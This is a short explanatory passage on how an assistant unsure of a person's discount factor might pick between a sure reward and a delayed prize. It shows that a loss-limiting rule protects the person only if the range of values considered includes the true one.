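The cautious choice is sometimes the uncertain one. Suppose the assistant in the delayed prize example has data only on three-step choices, and the discount factor is known to lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The prize could then be worth anything from 1.88 to 4 units. The person could lose up to 1.5 units if the assistant takes a sure 2.5 units, but at most 0.62 if it takes the prize, so an assistant designed to limit the largest possible loss takes the prize. If the sure amount is 3.2 units, the same rule selects it, and the person loses 0.8. In that case it would be better to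 observe some one-step choices first, if there is time.

Caution protects the person only if the range of rewards the assistant considers includes the true one. An assistant that considers discount factors from 0.85 to 0.95 concludes that the prize is worth between 1.60 and 2.23. It then calculates that taking the 2.5 units carries no risk, and takes them.
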